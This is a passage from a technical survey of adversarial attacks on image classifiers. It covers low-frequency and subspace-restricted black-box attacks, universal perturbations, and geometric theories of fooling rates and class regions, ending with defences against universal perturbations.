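Restricting the attack to low frequencies removes 98% of the dimensions but makes the required perturbations only 1.6 times as long, compared with eight times for a random subspace. The low-frequency subspace is therefore much better aligned with the network's gradients than a random one. The last row is harder to interpret because the attack failed on nearly half of the images, which were probably the ones that needed the longest perturbations.

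If the boundary is flat, a relative length of 1.6 means that the subspace contains about 63% of the gradient's length. The formula $a^2 d/k$ then suggests that an attack could use about 25 times fewer queries, but the measured reduction was considerably smaller.

Guo and colleagues modified two attacks. The boundary attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from a random image that the network already misclassifies, takes a random sideways step, moves slightly towards the original image, and keeps the new point if the label is still wrong. The second attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate the gradient from the loss at randomly perturbed images:

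$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z + \eta_i)\,\eta_i,$$

where $z$ is the current image and the $\eta_i$ are random noise vectors with standard deviation $\sigma$. In both cases, the only essential change is to draw the noise from low frequencies.

For the boundary attack on ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Success meant reaching a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 12.27. For the NES attack, which aimed at a chosen class with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, the median fell from 22,389 to 12,444 and the average from 31,879 to 17,558. Its success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

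The modified boundary attack saves some queries by fixing the size of the sideways step, so it needs one query per round instead of two. This part of the saving is unrelated to frequency. The attack also chooses a frequency range for each image by running several ranges in parallel and dropping the least successful. The NES attack kept half of the frequencies in each direction, or a quarter of the dimensions, so under the formula the number of queries could fall by at most a factor of four. The measured reduction was a factor of 1.8.

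Later query attacks kept this subspace. One version of *QEBA* (2020), another decision-boundary attack, draws its random samples from low-frequency cosine waves. *GSBA^K* (2025), which attacks the network's top $K$ predictions rather than only the first, does the same. The *GSBA^K* paper gives the example of a 9,408-dimensional subspace for a 224 by 224 colour image, one sixteenth of the total dimensions. Both papers justify the choice by stating that low frequencies contain most of an image's important information, including gradient information.

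### Low frequencies against defended networks

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether the advantage comes from low frequencies or from searching a smaller space. They compared perturbations restricted to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency dimensions. They used a white-box gradient attack with momentum and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, or 32/255 for targeted attacks. They also tested how well the perturbations transferred.

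Low frequencies gave the highest success rate of the four in every setting. Restricting the attack to a smaller space chosen in another way generally made it worse than leaving it unrestricted, which is consistent with the argument that only alignment saves queries.

Whether low-frequency attacks outperformed unrestricted ones depended on the target. Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less successful against NASNet, an ImageNet network with ordinary training. The restriction also didn't help perturbations transfer between ordinary networks. These results are consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks needed fewer queries, because an attacker with exact gradients has no need to reduce queries, and the restriction only limits which perturbations it can use.

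Against a network with adversarial training, by contrast, low frequencies helped the attack when it had only one step, or ten steps and a chosen label to produce. They helped even more when Sharma and colleagues placed the four best defences from a 2017 competition in front of this network. These defences cleaned, resized, distorted or smoothed the image before the network classified it. The defences gave almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations made for the network behind them, and the winning defence gave none.

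Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences had relied on perturbations being high-frequency. Adversarial training had protected the network mostly outside the low-frequency subspace, so defended and ordinary networks were about equally vulnerable inside it. The researchers couldn't tell whether robustness at low frequencies is harder to achieve or whether the training had rarely included low-frequency perturbations.

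At an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 16/255, people could see the low-frequency perturbations when each colour had at most 128 by 128 frequencies, although the images remained easy to recognise. Unrestricted perturbations of the same norm were invisible. Comparing attacks at equal norm therefore overstates the advantage of low frequencies when the attacker wants to avoid notice.

Image size matters too. On CIFAR-10, the same restriction only weakened attacks, because small images have few dimensions and most of them are useful to an attack. Against an adversarially trained network, an unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of images, one restricted to 16 by 16 frequencies on 46.4%, and one restricted to 4 by 4 on 26.5%. SimBA's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 also took more queries on average with cosine waves (353) than with pixel values (322).

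### Tiles and learned subspaces

Neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so an attacker can divide the image into square tiles and change all the pixels in a tile together. With 8 by 8 pixel tiles, the perturbations to a 224 by 224 colour image lie in a subspace of 2,352 dimensions. This subspace contains the whole gradient if the gradient is constant across each tile. If the 64 values in each tile are unrelated, it contains only one sixty-fourth of the gradient's squared length, no more than a random subspace of the same dimension.

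*Prior Convictions* combines this similarity within images with a second source of prior knowledge, which is that the gradient changes little from one step of the attack to the next, so earlier estimates remain useful. Using both improved success rate and query efficiency by a factor of two to six over the best attacks of the time. When Guo and colleagues ran this attack with its default settings on ResNet-50 in 2019, it averaged 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5% of images, with perturbations averaging 5.00 in $\ell_2$ norm. SimBA used about a third as many queries and succeeded more often with smaller perturbations.

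An attacker can also learn the search space from data. *AutoZOOM* (2018) trains an autoencoder on unlabelled images to compress each image into a short code and then reconstruct it. The attack searches over the codes and uses the decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs images, to turn each code into a full-sized perturbation. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the perturbations lie on a curved surface rather than in a subspace, but the attacker still searches over far fewer numbers.

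For targeted attacks on Inception-v3, AutoZOOM has a published success rate of 100% with an average of 13,525 queries. Its perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ norm of 26.74, nearly three times that of SimBA's targeted perturbations on ResNet-50. The low-frequency NES attack needed more queries, 17,558, but its average norm was 6.92. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, AutoZOOM needed an average of 259 queries, with a norm of 3.53.

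Dohmatob and colleagues note that two other attacks from 2019, one by Yan and colleagues and one by Huang and Zhang, also use an independently trained network to choose the search space. The results of Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this gives the attacker a good starting guess if that network and the target share fooling directions, but that they may share few. The convolutional networks in their test shared only about two.

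Query counts for these attacks are hard to compare, particularly when an attack receives only labels. Guo and colleagues' 2019 results list an average of 30,000 queries for the low-frequency boundary attack, while the 2018 paper lists 2,926. The attack starts from a misclassified image and keeps shrinking the perturbation until it runs out of queries, so its query count depends on the chosen stopping point. The 2,926 queries are for reaching an average $\ell_2$ norm of 6.98, while 30,000 is the query limit in the earlier experiments and corresponds to a norm of 6.34. Comparing 30,000 with SimBA's 1,665 therefore exaggerates the difference, and SimBA also has the advantage of receiving probabilities.

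All these query counts are from 2018 and 2019, mostly for ResNet-50 with ordinary training. In the same experiments, Inception-v3 was noticeably harder to attack, and SimBA needed more than 10,000 queries for some images. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a current network would need.

### Finding a universal perturbation through queries

All the attacks above start again with each new image. A black-box universal attack makes its queries once and can then add the same perturbation to any number of images. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) developed DUAttack, a method of this kind that uses only the predicted label.

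Labels are more informative in a universal attack than in an attack on one image. With one image, the attacker sees no progress until the label changes, but with a set of $N$ images, the attacker can count how many labels have changed and use that count to guide a search.

DUAttack adapts SimBA's loop. In each round, it picks one colour channel and a diagonal stripe of pixels, one per column, that wraps around at the image's edge. It tries brightening and darkening the stripe, rescales the perturbation to the allowed size, and keeps whichever version changes more labels. Each step also includes 0.9 times a running total of earlier steps, so that later rounds do not undo earlier progress. Wu and colleagues chose stripes because the early layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to them.

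This makes DUAttack low-dimensional as well as universal. A 224 by 224 image has 224 such diagonals in each colour channel, and the perturbation is constant along each one. The search therefore takes place in a subspace of 672 dimensions, 0.45% of the total, although the paper does not describe it in these terms.

Wu and colleagues report that their perturbations outperformed both the original universal perturbations and those of Khrulkov and Oseledets, which require access to the network's internals. They also report success against a Microsoft Azure service. They call DUAttack the first decision-based universal attack, but Tsuzuku and Sato's 2018 search for a single wave also needed only predicted labels.

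Each round of DUAttack tests two versions of the perturbation on every image, so a round on $N$ images takes $2N$ queries, and 1,000 rounds on 100 images would take 200,000. The evolutionary search that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 takes about 205,000 queries if it tests every candidate on the full batch of images in each generation. SimBA averages 1,665 queries per image, so 205,000 queries would be enough to attack about 123 images separately. A universal attack can therefore save queries for someone with thousands of images to alter, but its success rate is lower. GoogLeNet still classified many images correctly after the evolutionary search, while SimBA fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image.

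## 2022–2026: how an attack's success depends on the subspace

Low-frequency attacks save queries because their subspace contains more of a network's gradient than a random subspace of the same size. In 2022, Dohmatob and colleagues used this idea to derive a lower bound on an attack's success in any subspace. Researchers can estimate this bound from a network's scores and gradients. In 2023, Godfrey and colleagues measured how the success of attacks in random subspaces depends on the number of dimensions and the norm. Their results closely follow a formula derived from a linear classifier.

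### Subspaces that capture the gradient

The 2022 theory covers classifiers with two classes. The classifier assigns $x$ to the positive class when $f(x) > 0$, and the attacker tries to move positive inputs into the negative class. The fooling rate of a subspace $V$ with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\epsilon) = \mathbb{P}\big(f(X+v) \le 0 \text{ for some } v \in V \text{ with } \|v\|_2 \le \epsilon \;\big|\; f(X) > 0\big).$$

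This is the success rate of the best possible attack in $V$, so no real attack can exceed it. Dohmatob and colleagues call the case where $V$ is one-dimensional a universal adversarial perturbation. It is more precisely a universal direction, although the choice of sign matters less than usual because all the attacked inputs start in the same class.

Some subspaces are useless. If $V$ is perpendicular to the gradient of a linear classifier, no perturbation in $V$ changes the score, however long it is. The theory therefore starts from the share of the gradient's length that lies in $V$. Let $\eta(x)$ be the gradient at $x$ scaled to unit length. A subspace is $(\alpha, \delta)$-viable if

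$$\mathbb{P}\big(\|P_V\, \eta(X)\|_2 \ge \alpha \;\big|\; f(X) > 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In words, $V$ captures at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's length at all but a share $\delta$ of the positive inputs.

A random $k$-dimensional subspace captures a fraction of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, for the same reason as in the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law of 2016. The probability of capturing less than $\sqrt{k/d} - t$ is at most $2e^{-t^2 d/2}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image and $k = 1{,}505$, or 1% of the dimensions, the typical fraction is 0.1. With $t = 0.01$, the subspace captures at least 0.09 for about 99.9% of inputs. For a single random direction, this bound is always above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

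An attacker who has seen some gradients can choose a better subspace. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\eta(X)\eta(X)^\top$ over the positive inputs. Its eigenvalues sum to 1, and each is the share of the gradients' squared length along its eigenvector. Let $V$ be the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors and $s_k$ the sum of their eigenvalues. Then the captured fraction $Z = \|P_V\,\eta(X)\|_2$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[Z^2] = s_k$.

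The proof that $V$ is viable takes one more step. The missing part, $1 - Z^2$, is never negative and averages $1 - s_k$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average $a$ can reach a level $t$ in at most a share $a/t$ of cases. Whenever $Z$ is below $\alpha$, the missing part exceeds $1 - \alpha^2$, so this happens for at most a share

$$\delta = \frac{1 - s_k}{1 - \alpha^2}$$

of inputs. If 20 eigenvectors account for 90% of the total, their span captures at least half of the gradient's length for all but 13% of inputs. If they account for only 50%, the guarantee covers just a third of inputs. A small viable subspace therefore exists when a few eigenvalues dominate, much like the singular values that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured in 2016.

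Dohmatob and colleagues call $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix, and in one description of their experiments they subtract the average gradient direction before computing it. This can remove the direction an attacker wants. For example, all gradients of a linear classifier point the same way, so the subtraction leaves nothing. The theorem, which they also present as a justification of Khrulkov and Oseledets' singular-vector method, fits a simplified version of that method, since the original used the Jacobian of a hidden layer and norms other than $\ell_2$.

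Whether one small subspace works for many inputs depends on what their gradients have in common. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a weaker result for individual inputs. If the network is linear near an input, the shortest perturbation that fools it is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so it lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes. This subspace can differ for each input, so the theorem does not imply that one small subspace works for many inputs. Tramèr and colleagues' counts of directions do not imply this either.

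Liu and colleagues tracked how PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the singular values of 1,000 images, and found that about 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet were close to zero. This describes how each image changes individually, and different images could still have unrelated perturbations. Their own attack is better evidence of shared directions. They trained an autoencoder on gradients from a reference network and unrelated images, then confined existing black-box attacks to the space it had learned. They report that this consistently improved the attacks across networks and datasets.

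### From the gradient to the fooling rate

A viable subspace lets the attacker lower the score at first, but the gradient may change before the input reaches the decision boundary. The main theorem therefore assumes a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. In the first version, the gradients at any two positive inputs differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs.

Suppose the attacker moves $x$ a distance $s$ against the projected gradient, and let $p = \|P_V \nabla f(x)\|_2$. A constant gradient would lower the score by $ps$. The change in the gradient can undo at most $Ks^2/2$ of this, so

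$$f(x_s) \le f(x) - ps + \tfrac{1}{2}Ks^2.$$

If the budget $\epsilon$ is at most $p/K$, the last term cancels at most half of the decrease $p\epsilon$, so the score drops by at least $p\epsilon/2$. In a viable subspace, $p$ is at least $\alpha\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ for most inputs. The attack then succeeds on those inputs if the margin $m(x) = f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ is at most $\alpha\epsilon/2$.

The argument fails where $V$ captures too little of the gradient, which happens for at most a share $\delta$ of inputs. It can also fail where the gradient is very short. Let $\gamma$ be the largest share of inputs whose gradient is shorter than some $\beta$. For budgets up to $\alpha\beta/K$, this gives

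$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\epsilon) \ge \mathbb{P}\big(m(X) \le \alpha\epsilon/2 \;\big|\; f(X) > 0\big) - \delta - \gamma.$$

When $V$ is random, the left side is an average over subspaces.

For example, suppose 60% of positive inputs have a margin of at most 1, the subspace captures half of the gradient for 95% of inputs, and 5% of inputs have a short gradient. With a budget of 4, the threshold $\alpha\epsilon/2$ is 1. The attack can then fool at least $60 - 5 - 5 = 50\%$ of inputs, provided the gradient changes slowly enough for a budget of 4.

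If $f$ is convex and $V$ never captures more than a fraction $\tilde\alpha$ of the gradient, the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs with a margin of at most $\tilde\alpha\epsilon$. If $V$ also captures the same fraction everywhere, this upper bound and the lower bound differ by only a factor of two in the budget, apart from the error terms.

The second version of the theorem is meant for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the folds between linear pieces. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most $\theta$ within a distance $R$. The score then falls by at least $(p - \theta)\epsilon$ for any budget up to $R$, and $\alpha/2$ in the bound becomes $\alpha - \theta/\beta$. In the published theorem, this constant is $1 - \theta/(\alpha\beta)$, which omits a factor of $\alpha$ that appears in the proof. For a linear classifier, $\theta = 0$, so the printed constant is 1 for every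 viable subspace, which would make a subspace with 1% of the dimensions as useful as the whole input space.

Dohmatob and colleagues proved that wide ReLU networks with random weights in all but the last layer meet the flatness condition. But the proof requires every layer to be at least about $(\log w)^{40M}$ units wide, where $M$ is the number of layers and $w$ is the width of the widest. Even with two layers, ignoring unspecified constants, the widths must exceed $10^{200}$. The result therefore applies only in the limit of very large width, and evidence for real networks has to come from experiments.

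The first two experiments used networks with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, on random inputs labelled by a simple linear rule. One network kept its random initial weights, and only the output layer of the other was trained. The third used a LeNet fully trained to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 8. In all three, the researchers ran the fast gradient sign method inside random subspaces of several sizes, and the measured fooling rates stayed above the bound.

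They then computed the top eigenvector from the gradients at 1,000 examples and used it to attack a separate test set. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate rose rapidly with the budget, as the theory predicts. The task had only two classes, so a single dominant direction is less surprising than it would be with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Even a linear classifier has one gradient direction for every pair of classes, so the result does not show that a large network has such a small viable subspace.

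In the one-dimensional case, the theory implies that when the decision boundary is locally flat, it is closer along directions better aligned with the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses this relation to choose the starting direction of a query attack.

The theory roughly explains the size of the perturbations in the black-box attacks of 2018 and 2019. SimBA's pixel version averaged somewhere between 400 and 1,200 updates per image, so its perturbations should have been about 11 to 19 times as long as the shortest ones. DeepFool's perturbations on GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's length, or about 0.37 for a typical ImageNet image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Multiplying 0.37 by 11 to 19 gives a length of about 4 to 7, and SimBA's average on ResNet-50 was 3.98. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the networks differ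 and SimBA doesn't find the best perturbation in its subspace.

### How the budget grows in a random subspace

The 2022 bound applies to the $\ell_2$ norm, but many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead. Godfrey and colleagues extended the comparison to other norms. They found that the success of an attack in a random $k$-dimensional subspace depends on the budget and the dimension almost entirely through one number,

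$$\epsilon\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

and $p > 1$ is the norm that limits the perturbation. For $\ell_\infty$, $q = 1$, and for $\ell_2$, $q = 2$. An attacker with access to a random 10% of the dimensions therefore needs 10 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget, or $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the $\ell_2$ budget, to succeed as often as an attacker with access to all of them.

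The formula comes from a linear classifier, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. A perturbation with an $\ell_p$ norm of $\epsilon$ can change the score by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has an $\ell_p$ norm of $|f(x)|/\|w\|_q$. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change in the score is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014.

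If the attacker can change only a set $S$ of $k$ pixel values, only their weights count. The shortest perturbation then has a norm of $|f(x)|/\|w_S\|_q$, where $w_S$ contains those $k$ weights. When $S$ is random, each weight has a probability of $k/d$ of being included, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|w_S\|_q^q\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in S} |w_i|^q\Big] = \frac{k}{d}\,\|w\|_q^q.$$

Taking the $q$-th root gives $\|w_S\|_q \approx (k/d)^{1/q}\|w\|_q$. This step is exact on average only for $q = 1$, because the average of a root is generally smaller than the root of the average. The difference is small when $S$ contains many weights of similar size.

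Suppose there are four weights, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the attacker controls a random two of them. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the relevant quantity is the sum of the weights the attacker controls, which is 10 for all four and averages exactly 5 over the six possible pairs. For an $\ell_2$ budget, it is their Euclidean length, which is 5.48 for all four and averages 3.77 over the pairs, slightly below the 3.87 that the formula predicts.

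Losing dimensions can weaken an $\ell_1$ attack, even though $q$ is infinite for this norm and the resulting exponent of zero suggests no loss. In the example, the best $\ell_1$ attack puts the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest weight. That weight is 4 if all four pixel values are available, but the largest weight in a random pair averages only 3.33.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the formula on a small convolutional network for MNIST (98.95% clean accuracy), a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 (91.72%) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (72.84%). For each image, they randomly selected a new set of pixel values and ran 16 steps of PGD that could change only those values. They tried 32 budgets and 32 subspace sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each on ImageNet, where they used 10,000 validation images.

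With some standard step sizes, PGD never used its full budget, which would have made the attack look weaker for a reason unrelated to the subspace. They therefore chose larger steps, adjusted to the norm and the number of dimensions.

For a fixed $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ budget, the error rate fell sharply only once the attacker could no longer perturb about 90% of the dimensions. Plotted against the budget, the error rates for different subspace sizes formed separate curves, but these nearly coincided on all three datasets when the budget was rescaled by $k/d$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $\ell_2$. On MNIST, the $\ell_2$ result was similar when the attacker was given a randomly oriented subspace instead of a random set of pixels.

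This agreement covers much larger networks than the 2022 experiments did. It also extends to how many images an attack fools at a given budget, whereas Fawzi and colleagues had tested the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law through the length of the shortest perturbation. If an attacker can change only 50 of a system's 500 inputs, and those 50 behave like a random selection, an engineer can reasonably estimate the risk from the success rate of an unrestricted attack at a smaller budget.

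The rescaling has a limit under the $\ell_\infty$ norm because pixel values have a limited range. To match an unrestricted attack with a budget of 4/255, an attacker who controls about 1.6% of the pixel values needs a budget of 1. That budget covers the full range from black to white, so an attacker who controls fewer pixel values would need a larger budget than any image permits.

The $\ell_1$ experiments did not give a clear result. On MNIST, the curves were close together without rescaling when the attacker controlled a large share of the pixel values, but not when the share was small. Godfrey and colleagues then tried a correction that compares the expected largest of $k$ normally distributed weights with the expected largest of all $d$. For a digit, it implies a budget about 1.3 times as large with 78 pixel values as with all 784, and about 2.1 times as large with eight. This worked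 better for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success of $\ell_1$ attacks fell at the highest budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse. The fall therefore suggests that PGD was failing to find good perturbations. An alternative that changed one pixel value per step didn't fix this, because its 16 steps could change at most 16 values, and it failed on ImageNet. It is unclear, then, how much of the mismatch comes from the formula and how much from the attack.

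Godfrey and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks are locally linear and have many inputs. The linear model predicts the right exponents for both norms. But several other analyses lead to the same $\ell_2$ exponent, including Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for moderately curved boundaries, so the $\ell_2$ tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. Shafahi and colleagues' analysis of high-dimensional geometry appears to predict that success under an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budget does not depend on the dimension. Godfrey and colleagues did not call this a contradiction, because that analysis uses a series of inequalities and was not designed to predict the exact relationship.

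The formula also applies only to randomly chosen subspaces. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations were much shorter than it predicts, so the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to the risk when the attacker can choose the subspace.

### When any direction should work

Dohmatob and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't involve the gradient. It assumes that the positive region is a ball of radius 1 and that the inputs are spread uniformly over it. The attacker adds the same vector of length $\epsilon$, in any direction, to every input.

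An input stays in the positive class only if it is still in the ball after the shift. The inputs that stay therefore occupy the overlap of two unit balls whose centres are $\epsilon$ apart. Every point in the overlap is within $\sqrt{1 - \epsilon^2/4}$ of the midpoint between the centres, so the overlap fits into a ball of that radius. The volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius, which means that the share of inputs left inside is at most

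$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\right)^{d/2} \le e^{-d\epsilon^2/8}.$$

In $d = 784$ dimensions, a shift of length 0.2 leaves at most 2% of inputs in the ball. A shift a few times longer than $1/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to fool most inputs, and it is a universal perturbation in the strict sense because the same shift, with the same sign, is applied to every input.

The result extends to any positive region of finite size. Averaged over random shifts, a ball overlaps its original position more than any other shape with the same volume does. If $R$ is the radius of the ball with the same volume as the region, then in high dimensions a shift of $\epsilon$ in some direction moves about as large a share of the region outside it as a shift of $\epsilon/R$ does for the unit ball. The published theorem has $\epsilon/(2R)$, a weaker guarantee than its proof supports.

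A rough calculation shows how far this is from real images. Treat ImageNet photographs as uniformly distributed in a ball of radius 50,000, their average $\ell_2$ norm on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and shift them by 2,000. The relative shift is 0.04, and

$$\frac{d\epsilon^2}{8} = \frac{150{,}528 \times 0.04^2}{8} \approx 30.$$

By this calculation, at most $e^{-30}$ of the images, or about one in ten trillion, should keep their label. But in 2016, random vectors of this length fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images. The calculation is only illustrative, since nobody claims that the photographs of one class fill a ball, but the gap between the prediction and the result is too large for the exact shape to explain.

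The main problem is the uniformity assumption, because real images are much farther from the boundary than uniformly distributed points would be. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface, at an average depth of 0.33 for a radius of 50,000. A typical photograph is about 50 from CaffeNet's decision boundary, according to estimates from the 2016 experiments. A random shift of 2,000 moves a point near the surface outwards by about $2{,}000^2/(2 \times 50{,}000) = 40$. This easily moves a point at a depth of 0.33 out of the ball, but a point at a depth of 50 usually stays inside.

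The requirement that decision regions have finite size is also a problem, because with two classes at least one region must extend to infinity, and a linear classifier has no finite regions. Pixel limits make the space of valid images finite, but a shift can then move an image out of its region by giving it impossible pixel values, without changing the network's prediction.

Dohmatob and colleagues conjectured that inputs need not be uniformly distributed, as long as their density stays above some minimum throughout the region. Later measurements make it unlikely that real images meet even this weaker condition. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume that each class of images occupies in three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image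 generators, with each generator as a class.

For each class, they fitted a box around the images, with sides along the principal directions of the data. They wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda d}$, so $e^{-\lambda}$ is the geometric mean of the side lengths when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average $\lambda$ over the classes at four image sizes.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
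|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Generated images | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For the seeds, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 as the images get larger. The volume would fall exponentially with the number of dimensions even if $\lambda$ were constant, but $\lambda$ also rises. The exact values are uncertain, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had only a few hundred to a few thousand original images per class and made at least 30,000 from them by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. They describe the enlarged set as a numerical device for computing the volume, not a faithful sample of the class.

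They then used these values in a related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, under which most inputs have a nearby adversarial example if no class is too densely concentrated. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the theorem's guarantee covers only perturbations that change pixel values by about half of their full range. The attacks in their experiments needed mean squared changes of roughly $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, or about 1% to 0.1% of the range per pixel value, which is too small for the guarantee to apply.

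Attacks nonetheless became easier as image resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four types of training or defence, three datasets and four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. On the seed images, this change fell from $1.74 \times 10^{-6}$ at the lowest resolution to $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ at the highest for a classifier built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. An adversarially trained version of the classifier showed the same trend.

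The larger images were easier to attack in terms of the change per pixel value. But they had 39 times as many values, so the total $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29. An attacker with a fixed $\ell_2$ budget would have found them harder to attack.

The CLIP result is also, in effect, a test of restricted subspaces. CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a perturbation to a 64 by 64 image reaches the network as a smooth pattern with only 12,288 free values out of 150,528. *BlackboxBench* (2023) interprets resizing in this way, and attributes the lower success of its black-box attacks on images with fewer dimensions to the longer distance to the boundary within the smaller space. Going from 64 to 128 pixels per side quadruples the number of free values. For random subspaces, this should cut the required mean squared change by a factor of four,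 but for CLIP it fell by a factor of about two. This is consistent with smooth perturbations being better aligned with the gradient than random ones, though the classifier's final layers were also retrained at each resolution.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry or from the networks' architecture. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the cause is geometric but lies in the network's class regions instead of the data. They started from random noise images and altered each until a network assigned it to a chosen class with at least 90% confidence. They measured how many directions these images varied in using the participation ratio, which is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and $d$ when the variation is equal in all $d$ directions.

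For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while for natural images of a class it was about 10. On this account, each class region fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to every class region. Among 18 networks, those with lower ratios were more robust and had class regions that lay farther from images.

These results fit with the small volume of real image classes, since a network can assign a class a huge region even if the class's real images occupy almost none of it. But the participation ratio may partly reflect the vulnerability it is supposed to explain. Random noise varies about equally in all directions, so if a small change to noise makes a network confident, the altered images are still mostly noise and will have a high ratio. A robust network requires larger changes, which would lower the ratio even if the size of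 the class region were not the cause.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a model in which the class region is an ellipsoid. As the region's dimension rises to 3,072, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ is still four times the length of the longest perturbation allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The model shows that a high-dimensional region is relatively close to every point, but not that it is close enough for an imperceptible attack.

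### Directions outside the data

If real images vary in only a few directions, training does little to constrain a network in the other directions, and its gradient may point along them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves this for data that lie exactly in a linear subspace. Each training step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting values. This part doesn't affect the network's output on the training inputs, but it gives the network a large gradient perpendicular to them, and the gradient is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions.

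*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) objects that this vulnerability depends on large initial weights and on stopping the training early. As training continues, the other weights keep growing, and the part left over from initialization becomes negligible by comparison. Haldar, Xing and Song acknowledge that real training always stops at some point, but they don't consider this the main cause of the vulnerability.

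In their own model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset in all directions, including those that contain no signal. A trained network's weights are combinations of the training inputs, so they include these offsets even after full training. By the theorem, the perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks as the gap grows between the number of input dimensions and the number that carry the signal, and its $\ell_\infty$ norm approaches zero. New inputs from a cluster have the same offset as the training inputs, so the offset resembles the useful but non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described in 2019.

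Common image datasets have a large gap between the number of dimensions the data occupy locally and the number of input dimensions. Using three methods, Haldar and colleagues estimated that the data locally occupy between 13 and 38 of 784 dimensions for MNIST, and between 9 and 32 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Their theorem, however, covers only two-layer networks and two-class data with nearly perpendicular clusters.

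Neither theory identifies which small subspace an attacker should use. On MNIST, about 750 of the 784 directions are outside the data, so knowing that the gradient lies among them excludes very little.

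## 2017–2026: defences and guarantees against universal perturbations

A simple way to defend a network is to compute a few universal perturbations and train the network to resist them. In 2016 this gave VGG-F only limited protection, probably because a network has many universal perturbations that point in very different directions. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) computed 25 perturbations with bounded $\ell_2$ norm and 25 with bounded $\ell_\infty$ norm for each of three networks. Each fooled its network on at least 80% of images. No two bounded in the same norm had a dot product above 0.15, which for unit vectors means an angle of at least 81 degrees.

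Suppose training made a network immune to all combinations of ten such perturbations, all exactly perpendicular to each other. An eleventh perturbation, with a dot product of at most 0.15 with each of them, would have at most $10 \times 0.15^2 = 22.5\%$ of its squared length in their span. The part outside the span would have at least 88% of the original length, and the training would not have weakened it.

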